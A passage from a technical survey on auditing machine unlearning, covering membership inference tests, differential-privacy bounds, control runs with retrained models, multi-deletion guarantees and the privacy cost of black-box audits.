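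Chance also affects the results, because the researchers take each image's largest ratio over all thresholds. At the threshold that gives one false positive in 250, the ratio for an image that left no trace would exceed 2 about 31% of the time and 7.4 about 2% of the time. In a separate check, they retrained without the deleted images instead of unlearning them, and some retained images still failed. If that retraining was private, its guarantee rules out true violations, apart from δ, so those failures must come from the criterion or from chance. But Hayes and colleagues found harm to retained images in ordinary networks, which makes some real harm more plausible here.

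Gu and colleagues also made the attack faster. They train only two shadow models per image, one with the image and one without it, and fit normal distributions to the scores of 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies. On CIFAR-10 this took about a ninth as long as the full attack, and the detection rate at 1% FPR was 10.3%, compared with 9.7% for the full attack. The copies capture how one model's score varies with changes to the picture, but miss the variation between models. The error rates for each image still come from the 500 networks, so the shortcut can weaken the test but doesn't change what its errors measure.

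### Noisy training and hard examples

Differential privacy sets the same limit on every record's influence, although most records influence a model far less than the limit allows. Sepahvand and colleagues use the differences in influence between records to predict how long each one takes to unlearn. In their theory, the model's owner adds Gaussian noise to every training update, and unlearns by continuing the same noisy training on the retain set.

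They give each example a privacy loss, a sum over all training steps of a term that grows with the example's gradient divided by the noise. This loss limits how much the distribution of trained models would change without that example. The change is measured by Rényi divergence, which is neither μ nor ε but can be converted into an (ε, δ) guarantee. The number of unlearning steps that guarantees a given closeness to retraining grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so doubling an already large loss adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

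The learning algorithm affects the unlearning guarantee. Training with less noise raises every example's privacy loss, so the same number of unlearning steps give a weaker guarantee. Training length also matters, because the bound contains a term that no amount of unlearning removes. This term arises because unlearning gives the model extra training that the retrained model never had, and it is large when training stops long before the distribution of models has settled.

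To test the prediction, Sepahvand and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by privacy loss, estimated from 35 saved copies of a single training run. They formed five forget sets of 1,000 images, from the lowest privacy losses to the highest, and fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on each retain set. They counted the epochs until the unlearned network came within 5% of a retrained one on accuracy or on a simple membership inference attack, averaging over ten runs.

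Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn at every noise level plotted. The same was true of ordinary training with no added noise, where the losses were calculated by assuming a small amount of noise. Once the assumed noise was small, its exact amount hardly affected how the privacy losses ranked. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the rank correlation was 0.99 between noise levels of 0.001 and 0.0005, but 0.70 between 0.01 and 0.001. The pattern also held for ℓ1-sparse unlearning and for a different architecture (a vision transformer). It began to weaken with forget sets of 10,000 images, because average privacy losses differ less between such large sets.

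The theory is weaker for whole forget sets than for single examples. The bound for deleting each set of images together was the same even for sets that needed clearly different amounts of time. The prediction for sets therefore relies on the experiments, which use the average of the individual losses.

These results are times, not values of μ or ε, and the analysis of the NeurIPS competition showed that coming within 5% on accuracy is a loose standard. Sepahvand and colleagues also tracked the planted-noise score. They planted weaker noise than Pawelczyk and colleagues did, with a variance of 0.062, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable, though Sepahvand and colleagues' scores can show progress within their own experiments.

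### The same code on different data

Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran each heuristic on two kinds of forget set from CIFAR-100. The uniform split draws the images at random. In the adversarial split, the forget and retain sets have at most one class in common. They also tested the algorithms on Shakespeare's plays, with a small network that predicts the next character. All values below are lower bounds on ε at δ = 0.

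| Unlearning algorithm | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Interleaved, raising the loss every second step | about 100 | 0 | 13.2 |

Two of the algorithms failed severely for some choices of images and mildly or not at all for others. The interleaved method was also sensitive to its settings on the adversarial split. When it raised the loss on the forget set only every fifth step, its bound on that split was 66.

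Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen forget images share features with the retained ones, so continued training preserves part of what the model memorised. This explanation fits the Hessian-based and interleaved results but not the other two, whose bounds stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Ascent on the adversarial split also shows that accuracy can be misleading. The unlearned network classified only 2.5% of the pool of candidate images correctly, compared with 59% on the uniform split, yet the bound of 86 shows that its confidence still depended heavily on which images it had trained on. Retraining without a whole class also gives very low accuracy on that class, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that the network had forgotten the images.

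The Shakespeare column is on a different scale. The forget pool was the lines of 33 of the 300 speaking roles, cut into 400 pieces, and the auditor made only 100 guesses. With ten runs, even perfect guessing would give a bound of about 34, compared with about 1,040 for CIFAR-100, so fine-tuning's 16.1 doesn't mean that the text network forgot more. That bound corresponds to about 88% correct guesses, compared with 66% for the images, though the auditor guessed on only the clearest quarter of the text and on two-thirds of the images.

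Ascent allows a fairer comparison. With 100 guesses, its bound was 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on Shakespeare. The difference may come from the training and unlearning settings rather than the data. The Shakespeare network trained for 15 epochs instead of 400, and its ascent steps used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001, which probably made unlearning much more aggressive.

None of the experiments by Sarmasarkar, Gu, Sepahvand and their respective colleagues varied only the optimiser, the batch size or the length of training while keeping the unlearning code and the test fixed. The comparison of learning rates in the rewind-to-delete audit comes closest, but those networks had learned almost nothing. Sepahvand and colleagues varied the noise in training and unlearning together. Zhang and colleagues changed only the limit on the weights, but they measured distance, not error rates. The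 effect of early stopping on μ in the worked example is therefore a theoretical prediction that none of these experiments tested.

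## What an audit cannot establish

The lower bounds on ε in the last two sections ranged from 0 to 142.5. A high bound refutes a claim of good unlearning, because a procedure that satisfied the claim would rarely produce such a result. A low bound doesn't confirm the claim, because the test may have been too weak to detect a violation. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set up their audit as a one-sided hypothesis test, which can reject a value of ε as too small but can't show that a value is large enough.

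Some tests use too little data to fail any model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained small language models on invented facts and made them unlearn some of these. They checked whether each unlearned model predicted the deleted facts better than invented facts it had never seen. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight ranks between the two groups, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70. They tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and after correction for multiple testing, a model failed only if its p-value was at most 1/400. The check therefore passed all 820 models, whatever they remembered. With 16 never-seen facts instead of four, it failed 498 of them.

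### Control runs

An auditor can judge how informative a pass is by running the same test on models for which the correct result is known. The original model contains the full influence of the forget set, so the test should detect it there. If it doesn't, finding no influence after unlearning is not evidence that the unlearning worked. The membership inference attack on the planted-noise network failed this check at low false positive rates (FPRs). *OpenUnlearning* (2025) checks unlearning metrics in a similar way, by measuring how well each one separates models that contain the target knowledge from models that don't. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) also uses pools of both kinds of model.

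The original model is an easy case because it retains the full trace of the data to be forgotten. A test could detect that trace and still miss a weaker one left after unlearning. To check for this, the auditor can test a model after running only part of the unlearning update, as Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) do in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* to imitate an owner who skips some of the work. The auditor may also need a stronger attack. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that even Hayes and colleagues' per-example attack greatly overestimated how well unlearning worked on language models.

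A retrained model never used the forget set, so the test should find nothing. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, ran this control on two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 200 texts in the forget set. They used a membership inference attack to compare the forget set with texts not used in fine-tuning. If the test is valid, the area under the ROC curve should be close to 0.5, and they accepted values from 0.45 to 0.55. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the last column converts them to μ, assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve.

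| Benchmark and model | Area under ROC curve after retraining | Implied μ |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, Llama | 0.474 | 0.09 |
| ArxivMIA, Qwen | 0.473 | 0.10 |
| BookMIA, Llama | 0.122 | 1.65 |
| BookMIA, Qwen | 0.257 | 0.92 |
| BookMIA, Qwen, matched comparison texts | 0.523 | 0.08 |

The true μ is 0 in every row, so without this control an auditor using BookMIA would have blamed the unlearning algorithm for a fault in the test. The deleted and comparison texts came from different groups of books, because the benchmark's labels describe what a model probably saw in its original training, not in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the other 800 texts presumably made the whole group easier to predict, including the deleted texts. Choosing comparison texts from the same group as the deleted texts fixed the problem, but Gulati and Wunder tried this on only one model, after seeing the failure.

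They also measured how much a model changes without any deletion. Fine-tuning again on all the data with a new seed hardly changed the average loss on the forget set. A routine update on 200 new texts changed it by 13% of the retraining effect on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. So if an owner has updated a model since the deletion, the retrained model needs the same updates.

Yang and Yeung also ran their tests on retrained models. A certificate with fixed thresholds rejected the retrained model in 44 of 45 combinations of model and seed, so its rejections were uninformative. On a separate set of test questions, the comparison with never-seen facts rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. But only 28% of the unlearned models that passed this comparison were within retraining noise of the never-learned level.

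These controls show whether a test works, but not whether its estimates of μ are on the right scale. Checking the scale requires two distributions with a known μ. The auditor can create them by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the weights of a retrained model and to those of a copy shifted by a distance σ towards the original model. By the formula in the first section, μ is then exactly 1. The noisy copies need no further training, so the auditor can make thousands. With 1,000 of each and the best test, the 95% lower bound on μ should be about 0.83. If the audit's usual score gives 0.2 instead, it discards most of the evidence. In the convex audits, output perturbation provided the known μ, and the μ calculated from the measured error rates matched the certified value of 4.5, but this calibrates the audit only for linear regression, not for neural networks.

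A model can also pass an audit because unlearning damaged it. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. Four brought the attack to chance level on average, but each of these also multiplied the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on retained text by more than 12.

### One deletion and many

Most audits cover a single deletion request, but an owner may release a new model after each of many requests. Suppose each release has μ = 0.1 and gets fresh, independent noise. An observer who keeps a hundred releases can treat all their weights as one long list. Squared distances add, so for the whole sequence

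μ = √(0.1² + 0.1² + … + 0.1²) = √(100 × 0.01) = 1.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate rises from 6% for one release to 26% for the sequence. An audit of one release could easily miss this, because distinguishing a μ of 0.1 from zero by counting errors would typically take about 2,400 models of each kind.

The owner must add fresh noise to each release. If the owner reused the same noise, an observer could subtract one release from another, cancel the noise and see the exact change in the weights.

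In October 2026, Kuang and Xia proved a guarantee for the whole sequence of released models. Each release takes one Newton step from the original model and adds Gaussian noise. Suppose that, given everything released before it, release t satisfies a Gaussian guarantee with parameter μₜ. The sequence then satisfies one with parameter μ as long as

μ₁² + μ₂² + … ≤ μ².

This remains true even if people choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier models. The comparison is with a sequence of exactly retrained models that uses the same rule for choosing requests and adding noise.

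Adding independent noise at each release requires much more noise for the same guarantee. The upper limit on the Newton step's error grows roughly as m² after m deletions, so its square grows as m⁴. These squares sum to about M⁵/5 over M deletions with a release after each, compared with M⁴ for a single release after all M. The noise variance must therefore be about M/5 times as large, or 20 times for a hundred deletions. Kuang and Xia avoid this by keeping the old noise and adding a small fresh amount at each release. An observer who already has the previous model then learns only from the change in the error, which is much smaller than the error itself. For large datasets, the worst-case variance approaches that of a single release.

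The proof assumes a smooth convex loss, a fixed number of weights and far fewer total deletions than records. Once deletions exceed a preset limit, the owner retrains the model. The experiments measured accuracy rather than trade-off curves. On 24,000 credit records with 16 deletions and μ = 1, accumulated noise gave smaller errors than independent noise.

Heuristic unlearning of neural networks has no such guarantee, so a good result for one request doesn't show that a hundred requests would also go well. A later request might partly undo an earlier deletion. Wang and colleagues set out to study this possibility in 2024.

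### Who runs the audit

In most of the audits described so far, the researchers ran the unlearning algorithms themselves, so the results don't establish that a company ran them when someone asked for a deletion. According to Tang and colleagues, a dishonest provider can pass some verification schemes without unlearning, including ones that test a model's behaviour and ones that check a record of the computation. An audit that relies on material from the provider therefore needs independent evidence that the material is genuine.

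Even an honest provider's evidence can be hard to interpret. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a score that providers could use to show that they deleted a user's data. The score measures how much unlearning lowered the probability of each text, and how well this drop separates deleted texts from retained ones. If the separation is too small, extra training increases it directly. A high score then confirms that the model changed on the texts marked for deletion, but not that it resembles a retrained model. The full design also keeps the original weights in use. The deployed system drafts its answers with the original model and rejects drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model, so its outputs may reveal little.

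### The privacy cost of queries

An outside auditor may only be able to send inputs to the model and read its predictions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a model can pass tests of its predictions while traces of the deleted data can still be recovered from its internal representations. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that a few deleted records can remain perfectly identifiable even when the average over queries is good.

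In June 2026, Tang and colleagues published a proof that audits of this kind can also expose the people whose data remain. In their setting, a dishonest owner carries out only a fraction η of the unlearning update. The auditor follows the rules but would also like to know whether a certain record is in the retain set. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the weights and has a ridge penalty, so training has a single solution. Unlearning is one Newton-type step.
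- The auditor sees predicted probabilities with some Gaussian noise, but no weights or gradients.
- The auditor knows the forget set, and chooses queries without reference to the retained record.
- The retained record and the forget set influence the weights in directions that are not exactly perpendicular.

Let the FPR be the probability of accusing an honest owner, and the false negative rate (FNR) the probability of missing the dishonest one. The auditor's advantage over guessing whether the record is in the retain set is then at least

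κ · (1 − FPR − FNR), minus error terms,

with κ capped at 1. This factor is

κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) · (influence of the retained record / influence of the forget set),

where ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two influences align.

The two kinds of information are linked because each concerns a small shift in the weights. Skipping part of the update shifts the weights along the forget set's influence, and including the retained record shifts them along that record's influence. If these directions overlap, a query sensitive to one shift is also sensitive to the other. Detecting a smaller omission requires a more sensitive query, so κ grows as η approaches 1.

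In simulations with a small logistic regression, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed retained records when the forget set was at most 10% of the data. An audit with both error rates at 5% would then give an advantage of at least 0.18, before subtracting the error terms.

Those terms limit what the proof establishes. One record among n shifts the weights by roughly 1/n. With a fixed number of noisy queries, the guaranteed leak shrinks at least that fast as the dataset grows, and one of the subtracted terms shrinks at the same rate. So the theorem doesn't guarantee a sizeable leak from a large dataset, and the evidence for the leak's size comes mainly from the simulations. There is no proof for neural networks, but experiments on purchase records and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with more queries making it easier both to detect incomplete unlearning and to identify retained records.

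An auditor who is already allowed to see the retain set learns nothing new about who is in it, and can choose queries that avoid the overlap. Most retained records were barely aligned with the forget set, and typical values of κ fell as the forget set grew. Differentially private training limits what an audit leaks about the retain set, but it also weakens the evidence of incomplete unlearning. Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve this trade-off, because the auditor can compensate with more queries. Cryptographic proofs that the owner ran the algorithm could replace queries, although dishonest owners can get around some of them. Tang and colleagues consider it an open problem to design an audit that is private, sound and resistant to forgery.

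Perfect unlearning also can't hide a deletion from someone who has the original model. Gulati and Wunder compared models before and after exact retraining, and their two best detectors separated deleted from retained texts with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99. But if only one text in 101 were deleted, only 37% to 79% of the texts flagged would have been deleted.

### Large models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, and a few retrained copies provide very little evidence about the trade-off curve. With the confidence limits used earlier, three models of each kind give no positive lower bound on μ, even if the test makes no errors. A positive bound requires at least six of each, and with six, an error-free test supports only μ ≥ 0.2.

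| Method | Training runs beyond the audited model | Use on a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting errors over retrained and unlearned models | Hundreds of each kind | Short fine-tuning runs only |
| Likelihood-ratio attack on each example | Dozens to hundreds | Short fine-tuning runs only |
| Guessing which half of a pool was deleted | About 60 for heuristic algorithms | Short fine-tuning runs only |
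| Planted noise | None | Yes, with noise planted before training and access to gradients |
| Calculating μ from the weights and the noise | One | Convex parts only, such as a final layer on fixed features |
| Comparing deleted texts with matched unused texts | A few, to validate the comparison | Yes, but gives no curve against retraining |

Fine-tuning is the most practical setting for controls. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, retraining took 150 update steps because it started from the same base model and trained a small set of added weights. They suggest retraining a few times to validate a test, then using that test on unlearning methods that need less compute. With three seeds, they can detect a broken comparison but can't establish that two distributions are equal.

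Another option is to test the procedure on smaller models. Yang and Yeung used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters because each combination of model and seed needed its own retrained reference. It is unknown how well results at that size predict results for much larger models. Planted noise avoids this extrapolation, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 355 million parameters.

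### Records and knowledge

All these methods measure the influence of particular records. A model without that influence can still output information the records contained. Suppose a publisher asks for a novel to be deleted and the retain set includes reviews that quote it. A retrained model may reproduce those quotations, yet its μ is 0 by definition. Training a model to refuse every question about the novel could make it less like a retrained model and raise μ.

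Duplicates cause a similar problem. If a record appears fifty times and the owner deletes one copy, the original model may be almost indistinguishable from one retrained without that copy, even before any unlearning. A low μ is then correct, but the model may still reveal information about the person the record describes, because it was trained on the other forty-nine copies.

Invented facts help to separate the two questions, because a model can't learn them from other data. Yang and Yeung found that unlearned models could closely match a retrained one on the wording used in training but still predict reworded versions of the deleted facts much better than facts they had never learned. That knowledge must have come from the forget set, whereas knowledge of real facts could have come from other documents.

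Even when the retain set contains no copies of a text, an audit of a fine-tuned model cannot establish that the text's influence is gone if the base model was also trained on it. Repeating the fine-tuning without the text leaves that earlier influence in place, so the retrained model has it too. Even a perfect audit result therefore covers only the fine-tuning.
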